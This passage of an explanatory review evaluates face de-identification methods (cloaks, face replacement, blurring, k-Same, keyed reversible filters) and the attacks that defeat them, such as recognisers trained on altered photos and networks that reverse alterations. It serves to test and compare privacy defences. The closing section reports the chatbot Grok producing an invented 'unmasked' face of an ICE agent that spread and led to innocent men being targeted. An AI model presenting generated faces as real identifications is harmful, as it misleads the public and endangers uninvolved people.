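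The table gives Recall@1 in two situations. In the first, the method has altered only one of the two photos that the search should match, as when a viewer searches with a frame from an altered clip and the gallery holds the speaker's ordinary headshot. In the second, it has altered both photos.

| Method | One altered, ordinary recogniser | One altered, trained recogniser | Both altered, ordinary recogniser | Both altered, trained recogniser |
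|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 89.6% | 25.5% | 88.5% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 48.4% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 82.3% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 88.0% | 2.6% | 91.1% |

With one photo altered, every method worked very well against an ordinary recogniser, which found the right person in only 0.5% to 3.6% of searches, or at most seven of 192. After training, searches found the right person 48% to 90% of the time. WDP protected people best, but about half of its users could still be identified. With only 192 searches, the true figure for WDP could be about seven percentage points higher or lower.

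Guo and Du also trained a network to restore the original picture before passing it to an ordinary recogniser. This easily defeated TIP-IM, with a Recall@1 of 96.9%, but reached only 25.5% on PerceptFace and 3.1% on WDP. A developer who had tested only against restoration would have concluded that WDP was safe.

Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that retraining a recogniser against Protego is impractical for a large search engine because someone would have to label the cloaked photos by hand. But Guo and Du didn't need labels for scraped photos, since they made their own altered copies of photos they already had. Their trained recogniser also worked on the patterns of people who weren't in its training data, even though Protego gives each user a different pattern.

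The remedy suggested for PerceptFace, limiting how often anyone can use it, also looks weak. At 50 photos a day, an attacker would need six weeks to make 2,048 altered images with one account, and less with several. Guo and Du also tested smaller sets, down to 32 people with two photos each, and report that the attack can still succeed with little data. PerceptFace's developers have also published their code, so an attacker could easily get around a limit on their service.

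The study was limited to still photos of celebrities, and its gallery was about 30,000 times smaller than PimEyes's. A search for the same face would probably be less accurate in a larger gallery. Each attacker had also trained on the method used to alter the photos, whereas a real search engine would have to find out which tool a user had chosen. A larger gallery and an unknown tool would not help much against someone determined to identify one speaker, who could narrow the search to likely people and try the few popular tools in turn.

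Guo and Du say that a photo probably can't stay recognisable to people while hiding the identity from machines, but that their evidence isn't strong enough to prove it. One argument against their view is that friends choose among a small group of people they know, so a clue far too weak for a search of PimEyes's gallery can be enough for them. In principle, a filter could keep enough of the face for friends to recognise but too little for a search of the whole web.

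The methods in the study kept far more identifying detail than friends need. With PerceptFace, a recogniser still picked the right person out of 107,676 photos 82% of the time, which it could not have done if the filter had kept only the small amount friends need. A filter that kept only that much would look much more like face replacement, and it would share the 2019 filter's weakness against an employer with staff photos.

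### One false identity for every photo

The both-altered columns show that altered photos of the same person can be linked without a trained attacker. When all of the photos have gone through PerceptFace, an ordinary recogniser matches them to each other 92% of the time.

PerceptFace gives each person a stable false identity because its small network always makes the same change to the same embedding. Two photos of Alice start with similar embeddings, so they end up with similar new ones. The recogniser no longer matches the altered photos to Alice, but it still matches them to each other. Guo and Du compare this to replacing a name with a fixed code, which hides the name but lets anyone collect all the records that carry the code. The altered photos also stand out because most people in the gallery use no protection, so few other faces have similar embeddings.

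Suppose a patient puts all her pictures through PerceptFace, including her clips about bipolar disorder and the headshot on her employer's website. A viewer who searches with a frame from a clip will probably find the headshot, with her name beside it. A recruiter who searches with the altered headshot will also find the clips. If she had altered only the clips, an ordinary search would have missed the link about 96% of the time. PerceptFace therefore protects her better if she leaves the headshot unaltered, whereas Fawkes works best when people cloak as many of their photos as possible.

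Protego's developers had noticed the same problem in most other cloaks, which push every photo of a person in much the same direction, so the cloaked photos bunch together. Protego's training therefore includes a term that rewards spreading a user's embeddings apart. For a small set of cloaked photos, it arranges the products of each pair of embeddings in a table called a Gram matrix. Training maximises the determinant of this table, which grows as the embeddings point in more different directions.

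In the main test of Protego, an ordinary recogniser retrieved 72% of a person's photos when none were protected and 18% when both the search photo and the gallery photos were cloaked. Without the spreading term, the cloaked figure was 79%, which is worse than no protection. Guo and Du also found that the term works against an unaware attacker. Searches between Protego photos succeeded only 2.6% of the time in that case, but 91% of the time with a trained recogniser. The term scatters the embeddings that ordinary recognisers compute, but the photos still show the same face.

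### What randomness or a key would cost

A filter could give each photo a new, randomly chosen false identity so that nobody could link the photos. This suits a single anonymous clip better than a weekly series, whose viewers may want a familiar face. A lookalike method may also have too few identities to choose from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that people who look very similar to a given face but have a different embedding are rare.

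Random changes to a face are also unlikely to stop an attacker who can train a recogniser, if the person is to stay recognisable to friends. The attacker can run the de-identification tool many times on the same face and train the recogniser to ignore whatever varies between the results.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each user's cloak depends on a secret that the attacker doesn't have. Training a recogniser on other people's cloaked photos might then not help it with that user's photos. They say no existing cloak does this and designing one is an open problem. Even if someone succeeded, an attacker could wait for a later recogniser, which might be immune to that whole kind of cloak.

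Guo and Du suggest a filter that would replace the face with a different one before posting. Only trusted viewers would have the key to restore the original. Wei and colleagues require that the right key restore the original and that any other key fail. If the design is sound, a trained recogniser shouldn't be able to undo the change without the key.

Friends can no longer recognise the face just by looking at the photo. They need the key and an app that can use it, so a relative who comes across the picture on an ordinary website sees a stranger. This drawback seems unavoidable, because the method protects the face only by hiding it from everyone without the key, including friends.

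Reversibility can also weaken the disguise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that RiDDLE, a filter that can restore the original face with a password, generally changed the embedding less than an irreversible filter did, even though RiDDLE redraws the whole head. They attribute this to RiDDLE having to keep the original recoverable.

A reversible photo has the same permanence problem as a cloak, because every saved copy contains what is needed to rebuild the real face. If a friend loses a phone with the key on it, anyone who gets the key can recover the face from all the copies already made with it, and the owner can't change the key for those copies. A patient who only wants strangers to see her expressions gains nothing from reversibility and is better off with a new face that nobody can turn back into hers.

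## How well do the methods hide faces from current recognition systems?

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because researchers have no standard test for de-identification. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers and counted over 60 datasets and 20 measures. One team tested whether its filter preserved expression, using faces labelled by expression, while another tested whether its filter preserved age, using faces labelled by age, so their results don't show which filter is better.

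Much of this happened because researchers usually check whether software still gets the labelled answer from the altered face, and no collection has labels for everything a filter might preserve. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues published a comparison that doesn't use labels. They run the same software on a face before and after alteration and measure how well the two answers agree.

### One test for twelve methods

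The team started with about 70 million images from four collections that researchers use to train face recognisers. They removed blurred images and duplicate people, enlarged small faces with restoration software, and balanced the rest by sex and ethnicity. This left 99,928 images of 2,069 people. They then ran twelve methods on every image and scored each method from 0 to 1 on five criteria.

The privacy score $P$ uses three recognisers, ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace. For each one it takes the cosine similarity $s$ between the original face and the altered one and computes $\tfrac12(1-s)$, then averages the three results. The quality score $Q$ combines similarity to the original picture with a measure of distortion. Three utility scores cover increasingly subtle information:

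- $U_1$ covers age, sex, ethnicity, expression and the positions of facial landmarks.
- $U_2$ covers gaze and micro-expressions, which are brief, slight facial movements.
- $U_3$ covers the pulse, which software can estimate from tiny changes in skin colour on video.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the five, which is 5 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For TIP-IM, the cloak described in the previous section, it is

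$$\frac{5}{\frac{1}{0.496}+\frac{1}{0.446}+\frac{1}{0.806}+\frac{1}{0.878}+\frac{1}{0.624}}=\frac{5}{8.241}=0.607.$$

This was the highest score of the twelve. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of the values it combines is close to zero. Adv-Makeup, which paints make-up around the eyes, scored above 0.9 on all three kinds of utility but only 0.012 on privacy. An ordinary average would have ranked it first, at 0.673, but its harmonic mean was 0.056, the lowest of all.

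The scale would give only 0.5 for privacy to a filter that turned the speaker into a stranger, because unrelated faces have a similarity of about 0. Such a filter's combined score could not exceed 0.833, even if it preserved everything else. TIP-IM's privacy score of 0.496 is therefore close to a stranger's. The scale also gives the pulse a fifth of the total weight, which makes sense for a video call with a doctor but not for a public clip. Without the pulse, TIP-IM would still come first, at 0.603.

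### Three methods out of twelve

A user cannot work out from the scores how many photos a recogniser would still match. To measure this, Wei and colleagues used three million pairs of different people to set a match threshold with a false accept rate of 0.001. They counted an altered photo as hidden if the recognisers' combined score for it and its original fell below that threshold. In a separate test, 22 volunteers saw originals and altered photos side by side and judged whether they showed the same person, with 44 judgements per method.

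| Method | What it does | Photos hidden from recognisers | Combined score | Viewers saw the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIAGAN | replaces the face | 95.9% | 0.369 | 11% |
| TI-DIM | cloak | 93.5% | 0.509 | 89% |
| TIP-IM | cloak | 93.0% | 0.607 | 91% |
| Chameleon | cloak | 27.0% | 0.508 | 93% |
| MI-FGSM | cloak | 8.0% | 0.343 | 98% |
| PGD | cloak | 7.9% | 0.321 | 100% |
| G2Face | replaces the face | 1.0% | 0.400 | 61% |
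| DiffAM | adds make-up | 0.4% | 0.394 | 64% |
| AMT-GAN | adds make-up | 0.2% | 0.282 | 73% |
| WeakenDiff | redraws the face slightly | 0.1% | 0.332 | 80% |
| DeID-rPPG | alters the face but keeps the pulse | 0% | 0.061 | 98% |
| Adv-Makeup | adds eye make-up | 0% | 0.056 | 98% |

Three methods hid 93% to 96% of photos, seven hid at most 27%, and two hid none.

The test was harder on the methods than a real search would be, because a search usually compares an altered photo with a different photo of the person. Wei's team had already tested most of these methods that way in March, in *FDeID-Toolbox*, using the LFW photo pairs. WeakenDiff cut the share of pairs that recognisers matched from 98% to between 43% and 56%, so it offers more protection than its 0.1% suggests, though still not much. Recognisers matched about 98% of pairs after Adv-Makeup or DeID-rPPG, the same as with unaltered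 photos, which confirms those methods' place at the bottom of the table.

The choice of people probably favoured the recognisers too. Each of the three was trained on one of the four collections used for the test, or on a closely related version of it, so its training data probably included many of these faces. A private person's altered face might be harder to recognise.

### Fifty photos

A success rate of 95% sounds high, but it applies to one photo. Suppose a woman runs 50 photos through a filter that hides 95% of them and posts them under one username. On average, a recogniser will match $50\times0.05=2.5$ of them, so two or three. If each failure were independent of the others, the chance of at least one match would be

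$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

The failures are not independent, because all the photos show the same face and went through the same filter. A filter that handles certain faces badly may fail on many of one person's photos and on none of another's. In the extreme case, it would fail on every photo of 5% of users and never on anyone else's, and the chance of at least one match would be only 5%. The true chance is probably between 5% and 92%. The average is 2.5 matches per user either way, and a single match to a named headshot would be enough to identify the account's owner.

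The result also depends on the recogniser and the threshold. Against AdaFace alone, TIP-IM hid 86.8% of photos, which would leave six or seven of the 50 exposed. At a stricter false accept rate of one in 10,000, CIAGAN hid 98.7% from the combined recognisers, which would leave an average of 0.65 of the 50 exposed. A search of billions of faces would need an even stricter threshold. Wei and colleagues did not measure Recall@1.

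### The disagreement over G2Face

G2Face hid only 1.0% of photos in the October comparison, although it ranks among the best methods in other tests. It replaces the face with an invented one, using a 3D model of the head to preserve the original shape and expression. Its developers, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), reported in *G2Face* that recognisers matched at most 1.9% of altered faces. Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025) got similar results in *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, where they compared the developers' published code with their own competing method.

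The table compares the four tests. The first column gives the share of LFW pairs that recognisers matched at a false accept rate of 0.001 after G2Face altered one photo in each pair. The second gives the average similarity between the original and altered faces. October's 0.58 is calculated from a privacy score of 0.210.

| Test of G2Face | Altered faces matched to another photo of the person | Similarity to the same photo before alteration |
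|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | 0.7% to 1.9% | 0.11 to 0.18 |
| Labarbarie and colleagues, October 2025 | 0.1% to 1.1% | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| *FDeID-Toolbox*, March 2026 | 76% to 88% | not measured |
| Wei and colleagues, October 2026 | not measured | 0.58 |

The results of a fifth test, in *Beyond Inference Intervention* (2025), are consistent with the first two. A search returned the right person first for only 1.5% to 2.2% of faces altered by G2Face. The paper should be read with some caution because every ArcFace result is the same for two other filters, DiffPrivacy and FAMS, which looks like a copying mistake. Like Labarbarie and colleagues' paper, it presents a competing filter, so neither research team had a reason to overstate how well G2Face works.

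The software around the filter may explain the gap. The developers and Labarbarie's team both gave G2Face tightly prepared crops of 256 by 256 pixels, the kind it had learned from. Wei's team runs every method through its own software, which finds, aligns and crops the face and then pastes the result back. A filter may work badly on faces in an unfamiliar position or size. The choice of pictures can't account for the gap, since the first three tests in the table all used LFW. The harder comparison with the person's own original photo can't either, because Yang's and Labarbarie's teams also measured that similarity and found it much lower. The recognisers were also similar.

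The ratings from October's volunteers support this. They gave G2Face's pictures 1.2 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.3 for unaltered photos, and 4.6 out of 5 for visible defects. A filter working as its developers intended should not produce pictures that bad. This explanation is still an inference, and running the October photos through the developers' own code would test it.

On this evidence, G2Face probably hides faces from ordinary recognisers when someone sets it up as its developers did. The 1.0% in October then reflects what can happen when someone else builds it into another program, which is how most users would get it.

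TIP-IM hid 93% of photos in October, but in March the same team found that recognisers still matched 79% to 93% of LFW pairs cloaked with it. TI-DIM did no better. The March cloaks could change each brightness value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the altered pictures stayed very close to the originals. The October cloak was probably much stronger, because volunteers rated TIP-IM's pictures 1.6 for naturalness and 4.3 for defects. If so, TIP-IM can hide 93% of photos only by obviously damaging them, and a cloak too faint to notice loses most of that protection.

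### What hiding the face costs

Three methods worked in October. Two were cloaks, and about nine in ten viewers still recognised the cloaked face when they saw it beside the original, so cloaks would not help a patient who fears that a colleague will come across the clip. The third, CIAGAN, hid people from viewers as well as from software, but it destroyed most of what the patient wanted to show. Software that correctly identified expressions in 78% of labelled photos was right in 37% after CIAGAN. Volunteers asked whether age, sex, ethnicity and expression still matched said yes 16% of the time.

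Wei and colleagues found no method that fewer than half of viewers saw through and that also preserved more than 70% of those four traits, even when they relaxed both limits somewhat. The volunteers were a convenience sample and often disagreed about naturalness, but the gaps between methods are much larger than that disagreement.

The March tests also covered some older methods, including the k-Same family, which groups similar faces and replaces each face with the group's average or with another member. With the version that uses another member, recognisers matched fewer than 1% of LFW pairs. Expression-recognition software was right for 16% of the altered faces, compared with 71% of unaltered faces and about 14% for guessing among seven expressions.

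Blurring a face removes its expression well before its identity, at least as far as software can tell. After a moderate blur, recognisers matched about 98% of LFW pairs, as many as before, while the accuracy of expression software fell from 71% to 54%. With a blur twice as wide, recognisers still matched 85% to 95% of pairs, and expression accuracy fell to 25%. Leiva-Montenegro, Gonzalez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Toolkit for Facial Deidentification*, found the same weakness when they tested blurring against the recogniser AdaFace. On two of their three photo collections, AdaFace scored a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair 99% of the time after either blurring or pixelation.

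Their results for KSameNet, a neural network that builds on the k-Same idea, are more encouraging. The recognition system AdaFace did no better than guessing on KSameNet's output, yet software that identifies expressions was right 67% to 72% of the time on one collection and about 50% on another. But both collections consist of people posing set expressions in a laboratory. Software that guessed the person's sex was also right only 56% to 58% of the time on the first collection, so the new face may keep the speaker's smile but appear to be of the other sex.

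Combining methods mostly leaves the same trade-off between hiding identity and preserving expression. In March, Wei's team ran CIAGAN and then added a TI-DIM cloak, which cut the share of matched pairs from 7% to 3% but left expression accuracy below 30%. They also blended a k-Same face with a lightly cloaked version of the original. The result looked good and preserved expression, but recognisers matched 98% of pairs because the blend reintroduced the original face.

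The October comparison concluded that no current method is both private and useful at every level, but this holds only for the twelve methods it tested. Of those, only CIAGAN, from 2020, and G2Face fully replace the face. The comparison left out newer diffusion filters such as NullFace, which ranks among the best in re-identification tests. In a separate comparison, Kung and colleagues judged that only NullFace and their own follow-up had no serious weakness in privacy, preserved traits or picture quality. They helped develop both, so an independent test of these filters would be more useful than another test of the cloaks.

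### Differences between groups

Wei and colleagues also split the combined score by sex and by seven ethnic groups. Women's and men's scores differed by at most 0.035 for any method, and the widest range across ethnic groups was 0.064. They conclude that the methods perform similarly across groups. This seems right for TIP-IM, which had gaps of 0.006 by sex and 0.014 by ethnic group. But the 0.064 range was for PGD, and it is a fifth of that method's overall score of only 0.321.

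A combined score can also hide a gap in privacy if another part of the score offsets it. When the team gave privacy half the weight, the range of Chameleon's combined scores across ethnic groups grew from 0.050 to 0.075, and Southeast Asian faces scored highest. A user would learn more from the share of photos hidden in each group, since even a perfect filter might protect groups unequally. Such a filter would make the speaker look like a stranger, and recognition software wrongly matches strangers far more often in some groups than in others.

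### Trained attackers and moving faces

All of these tests assume an unaware attacker. That matters most for TIP-IM, which performed best overall, because a recogniser that Guo and Du trained on its output found the right person in about 90% of searches. Nobody in the October or March study trained a recogniser on the output of CIAGAN or the k-Same methods, so those methods' high success rates are untested against an adaptive attacker.

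Wei and colleagues also scored privacy on still images only. They used video only for micro-expressions and pulse, and the *FDeID-Toolbox* paper lists identity leakage across frames as untested. In a 30-second clip of 900 frames, a filter that hid the face in 95% of frames would leave it exposed in 45. Neighbouring frames look alike, so those 45 would probably come in a few runs, such as when the speaker turns her head. One run can be enough for a search.

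## Can the original face be recovered from a blurred or replaced one?

An adaptive attacker can train a recogniser to work directly on altered faces, as Guo and Du did with cloaks. The attacker can instead use reversal, in which a network turns the altered picture back into something like the original, and then search with an ordinary recogniser. Reversal is worse for the person in the picture because it also gives the attacker a face that a colleague or neighbour might recognise.

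### What a blur leaves behind

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and the pixels around it. For example, if each new value is half the old one plus a quarter of each neighbour, a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 becomes 0, 25, 50, 25, 0. The bright spot is wider and dimmer, but anyone who knows the weights can work out where it was and how bright. The same blur turns fine stripes of brightness 100, 104, 100, 104 and so on into a uniform 102, and nothing in the result shows that there were stripes.

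Todt and colleagues distinguish inversion from reconstruction. Inversion means working backwards through the operation, as with the bright spot, and it can be exact. Reconstruction means filling in what has been lost, which is always a guess. For example, a person's two eyes usually have the same colour, so a network trained on thousands of faces can draw a likely eye where the picture no longer shows one.

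Pixelation divides the picture into blocks and gives each block its average colour. Todt and colleagues shrank faces of 224 by 224 pixels to 16 by 16 blocks, which keeps one value in every 196. The 768 values that remain outnumber the 512 in a typical embedding. Singling out one picture among PimEyes's 3.5 billion takes only about 32 bits, or 32 yes-or-no answers, and 768 values can hold up to 6,144 bits. Most of those bits describe lighting, pose and skin colour, but only a small share has to reflect identity for a match to be possible. A video probably reveals more than a photo, because the blocks cover slightly different parts of the face as the head moves.

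In 2016, Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov trained neural networks on pictures altered by three methods, including blurring and pixelation, and the networks learned to identify what the alteration was supposed to hide. The researchers suggested that human viewers were no longer the best test of whether a face was hidden. Todt and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper gave no evidence for this, and they tested it themselves. They asked 98 people whether an altered photo and an ordinary one showed the same person, and gave recognition software the same pairs after reversing the alteration. The software usually did better, though mostly by a small margin.

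### Averaging ten people into one

In 2005 Elaine Newton, Latanya Sweeney and Bradley Malin proposed k-Same, which replaces each face in a group of $k$ similar faces with the group's average. Because the average fits every member equally well, even someone who knows who is in the group can only guess whose face was replaced. The method mathematically guarantees that such guesses are right at most $1/k$ of the time, or 10% for groups of ten.

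Even if the guarantee holds, a stalker has only ten names to check. The guarantee also assumes one image per person and no new images or people after the first release, as Todt and colleagues note, so it doesn't suit people who post online.

Suppose a woman's photo goes out in January, averaged with nine other people. In June she releases another, averaged with nine different people. Each picture alone leaves ten candidates, so an attacker who knows the groups has a one-in-ten chance of naming her. But if both pictures appear on the same account, the attacker knows that they show the same person, who must belong to both groups:

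$$\lvert A\cap B\rvert = 1.$$

She is the only person in both groups, so an attacker with both pictures can identify her with certainty. If the groups had shared three other people as well, the attacker's chance would have been one in four. Real groups would probably overlap somewhat, since k-Same picks lookalikes and a person's lookalikes do not change much. But each further picture can only shorten the list of candidates, and someone who posts weekly would release 52 a year.

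Todt and colleagues therefore tested a variant that can handle several photos of one person. It averages each photo with the nine most similar faces from a separate set of 200 people who appear nowhere else in the test. The variant loses the formal guarantee, and the real face still makes up a tenth of each average.

### Reversing fifteen methods

Todt and colleagues tested two versions of that variant and 13 other methods on photos of celebrities. They altered the photos of 4,500 people and trained networks to turn each altered photo back into the original. They used photos of 300 other people to compare three attackers. The first, unaware of the alteration, searched a gallery of ordinary photos for a match to the altered photo. The second altered the gallery photos in the same way before searching, so that the recogniser compared altered photos with each other. The third reversed the alteration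 and then searched the ordinary gallery. They averaged the results over several recognisers.

The team built its own reversing network to find out how reversal works. Most image networks process a small patch at a time, which is enough to sharpen a blur. But shuffling a picture can move part of an eye to the opposite corner, so the team added a layer that connected every part of the picture to every other part. The network could then undo a shuffle of square blocks almost completely. It failed without that layer, which is good evidence that it was inverting the shuffle and not just drawing plausible faces.

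| Method | What it does | Result of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Block permutation, pixel relocation | Shuffles parts of the picture | Almost as recognisable as the originals |
| DP Snow | Turns half the pixels grey | Close to fully reversed |
| Fawkes | Adds a cloak | Highly reversible |
| Blur, pixelation, random noise, eye mask, k-RTIO (a see-through overlay), DP Pix (pixelation plus noise) | Hides or weakens detail | At least partly reversible |
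| DP Samp | Rebuilds the face from a sample of its pixels | Very little gained |
| k-Same (two versions), DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN | Blends in or substitutes other faces | At most 15% recognised |

Eleven of the fifteen were at least partly reversible. Averaged over all fifteen, recognisers identified 49% of people after reversal.

The methods that failed had kept the identity in some form. Shuffling removes nothing from a picture, and a picture with half its pixels turned grey still has a real pixel next to nearly every missing one. DP Snow failed even though it has a proof of differential privacy, a strict mathematical standard that limits how much a result can reveal about any one item in the data. The proof treats a single pixel as the item to protect, so it does not cover the person's identity. The attacker could recover the identity without recovering the exact colour of each pixel.

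The four methods that resisted reversal had overwritten the face. DeepPrivacy never gives its generator the real face, so there is nothing to undo, and CIAGAN also invents a face to fill a hole. In a k-Same average, nine-tenths of the picture comes from other people. With these methods a reversing network can only guess at the original, and its guesses sometimes made recognition worse. For DeepPrivacy, CIAGAN, one version of k-Same and the eye mask, comparing altered faces with altered faces worked better than reversing them, and even the unaware attacker did nearly as well as the reversing one. Todt and colleagues conclude that a recogniser does better with a missing feature than with a wrongly invented one.

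Some identity information may have leaked even where a method "resisted" reversal. With 300 people in the test, guessing would be right 0.3% of the time, so a rate near the 15% ceiling would still be far above chance. The reversing network was also deliberately simple, and its training rewarded pictures that looked like the original overall, not pictures that a recogniser would match to the right person. An attacker who cared only about identity could probably do better.

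The attacker doesn't need photos of the target, or even of real people. The network worked nearly as well for most methods when the team trained it on computer-generated faces. It does need training on the method used to alter the face. A network trained on one strength of blur did worse on other strengths, and much worse on faces altered by a different method. This limit does very little to protect blurred faces, because an attacker can see that a face is blurred and try a few strengths.

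Todt and colleagues also asked 450 people how natural the altered photos looked. Blurred faces scored above average, but so did DeepPrivacy's replacement faces, which were much harder to reverse. Someone who only wants to remove a bystander's face from a photo therefore has little reason to blur it rather than replace it.

### New faces with old edges

A replacement face can also reveal the original person's identity if it follows the original too closely. Some diffusion models generate the new picture from a drawing of the original's edges, or from a depth map showing how far each point is from the camera, which keeps the new person in the same pose and place. In tests of one such method reported by its developers, ArcFace could identify only 0.14% of the redrawn faces.

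Lorenz, Ludwig and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation*, argued that this figure was misleading because it came from a general photo collection rather than one with several pictures of each person. They redrew celebrity photos with the same method, trained a recogniser on pairs of ordinary and redrawn pictures, and tested it on 3,421 people who weren't in its training data. It put the right person first for 69.7% of redrawn faces when the gallery held about 14 other photos of each person, and for 26.3% when it held one. Many photos weren't necessary, since a similar network reached 64.5% with at most five each.

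To find out what was revealing people's identities, the team changed the inputs that guided the diffusion model and tested each version on about 100 people. The recogniser was right 72% of the time when the model used both edges and depth, 66% with depth alone and 64% with edges alone. The rate fell to 22% when the model used only the person's outline. Depth maps reveal about as much as edges because a depth map of a face contains most of its edges. Even 22% is far better than the roughly 1% expected from guessing, though some of that accuracy may come from the background, which the method leaves unaltered.

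Lorenz and colleagues also trained a recogniser only on edge drawings of ordinary photos, as an attacker with no access to the method would have to. The right person was among its top ten results 4.9% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. The paper's introduction describes this as identifying the correct person, but the result gives such an attacker a weak hint at most.

The method was made to enlarge training data, not to alter videos for posting, but a filter that keeps an expression also keeps some of the lines of the mouth and eyes. Someone would have to train a recogniser on each filter's output to find out how much those lines reveal about a person's identity.

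Kung and colleagues ran a much weaker test on NullFace, their diffusion filter that flips the sign of every number in the speaker's embedding. They flipped the signs again on the altered faces, but this did not recover the originals. The share of people re-identified rose from 0.08% to 0.31% on one photo collection and from 0.11% to 0.35% on another.

NullFace's developers explain this partly by saying that the result also depends on settings the attacker doesn't have, such as the guidance scale. That argument conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is known. The paper gives the guidance scale as 10, and the code is public. The developers also didn't train an attacker on pairs of original and altered faces, which is the kind of attack that worked in the other studies. NullFace may well withstand such an attack, but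 their test doesn't show whether it would.

### Faces locked with a key

Some filters are designed so that anyone who holds the key can reverse them. Investigators may need to see the real face of someone in security footage, or a court may need to know who gave anonymous testimony.

Labarbarie and colleagues built a reversible face-replacement filter on a diffusion model. It first works out the noise from which the model would draw the original photo. It then uses a 128-bit key to generate a long list of plus and minus signs and multiplies the noise by them. For example, the signs $(-,+,-)$ turn the noise values $(0.4, -1.2, 0.7)$ into $(-0.4, -1.2, -0.7)$. The model draws a different face from the flipped noise, and the face looks realistic because the noise is statistically just like any other noise. Multiplying by the same signs again restores the original noise, because two minus signs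 cancel.

A key with even one wrong bit produces another stranger's face or a badly corrupted picture. The table compares this filter with three other reversible ones on LFW photo pairs, showing how often ArcFace matched the restored face to another photo of the same person at a false accept rate of 0.001. For unaltered photos, the match rate was 99.1%.

| Filter | Matched after altering | Matched after restoring |
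|---|---|---|
| Labarbarie and colleagues | 0.6% | 70.5% |
| RiDDLE, password only | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| RiDDLE, password plus stored data | 0.6% | 29.9% |
| iFADIT | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| G2Face, no key needed | 0.6% | 76.3% |

Even with the right key, it isn't always possible to recover a usable face. In this test, the best keyed filter failed for about three people in ten, and RiDDLE and iFADIT restored almost no one from the picture and password alone. A court could not rely on video altered by any of these filters as its only record.

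G2Face restores faces well, but it doesn't limit who can restore them. It hides data about the original face inside the altered picture, and anyone who runs its software can extract that data. Someone who posted a clip altered with G2Face would be publishing their real face, hidden from ordinary viewers. Several teams have measured low match rates for G2Face before restoration, but those rates don't measure this risk.

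The keyed filter has a different weakness. As Labarbarie and colleagues describe it, the signs depend only on the key, so a user who keeps one key applies the same pattern to every picture. If one original leaked alongside its altered version, an attacker might be able to work out the pattern and use it to recover the user's other pictures. The team tested wrong keys but did not test this attack. Using a new key for each picture would prevent it, but the user would have to store many keys.

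### Reversal without the key

A key protects a face only if the altered picture shows too little of the face for a network to rebuild it. Kashyap and Ali tested this in *GAN-Invert* (2026) by training a separate network against each of ten methods to restore the originals without any key, using about 24,000 celebrity photos. The attacker knew the method but not the user's key or settings, and trained with keys of its own. Training took about five hours on one professional graphics card, which would cost around $12 to rent.

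Six of the ten methods are relevant to posted video because they produce natural-looking faces. The other four, VisualMixer, AVIH, Feature Subtraction and PRO-Face C, hide faces from people while letting software use the pictures, for example to recognise an authorised user. They don't suit a clip in which viewers should see an expression. For the six relevant methods, the table gives the share of faces that ArcFace identified correctly among 1,000 people, before and after reversal.

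| Method | What it does | Identified before | Identified after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled De-ID | New face, with password | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CLIP2Protect | Adds make-up | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| RiDDLE | New face, with password | 18.8% | 80.0% |
| Diff-Privacy | New face, with key | 20.1% | 82.2% |
| AMT-GAN | Adds make-up | 22.4% | 89.6% |
| Identity Transformers | New face, with password | 20.4% | 91.9% |

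After reversal, the rates for the four methods meant for software were between 91% and 95%. With 5,000 people to choose from, accuracy fell by about 13% on average.

These results may overstate the weakness of keyed filters. In the "before" column, ArcFace recognised 18.8% of RiDDLE's faces before anyone reversed them, while other teams have found rates below 1%. The rates differ because Kashyap and Ali adjusted every method until software could still judge age, sex, race and emotion correctly about 89% of the time, which meant altering the faces less. At that setting, the similarity between a RiDDLE face and its original was 0.59. Labarbarie and colleagues, who used the published software and weights, measured 0.04 with ArcFace, about the same as for two strangers.

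Kashyap and Ali found that reversal becomes unstable once the similarity drops below about 0.4, which puts RiDDLE at its usual strength outside the range in which the attack works well. They did show that turning a filter down so that it keeps more of a person's traits can make it reversible, whatever key the user chose.

They also offer a proof that a network can reverse any method that changes pictures by only a limited amount, with as small an error as one likes. The proof doesn't work as written. A filter could give two similar-looking sisters exactly the same new face while changing each picture only slightly, and no network could then tell which sister was in the original. The proof misses this because it divides pictures into clusters of near neighbours and treats the distance between a picture and the centre of its cluster as zero, which ignores differences that a filter might erase.

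Kashyap and Ali also report 93.6% recognition on the methods that Todt and colleagues had attacked, compared with 88.3% for the older network. They don't break these results down by method, and the 88.3% is hard to reconcile with the 49% average that Todt and colleagues reported across all fifteen methods. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN still prevent recognition.

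### The wrong face

A reconstructed face can look sharp and still show the wrong person. This happened in January 2026, after a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in Minneapolis. People on X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent in a still from an eyewitness video, and it produced a clear picture of a man's face.

NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the picture spread within hours, along with a name. At least two men with that name became targets of public anger, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Neither had any connection with the shooting, and the Star Tribune, NPR and others later identified the agent as somebody else. Nobody has established where the wrong name came from, so the picture may not have led anyone to it. But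 the picture seemed to show the agent's real face, which gave people no reason to doubt what they were sharing.

Grok could not have recovered the agent's face, because the picture did not record what was under the mask. It generated everything below the eyes. Hany Farid, a digital image researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details". Gizmodo rated the result about as useful as a random photo from the internet. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, searched for footage from the scene showing the agent without his mask and found none, so viewers had nothing to check the picture against.

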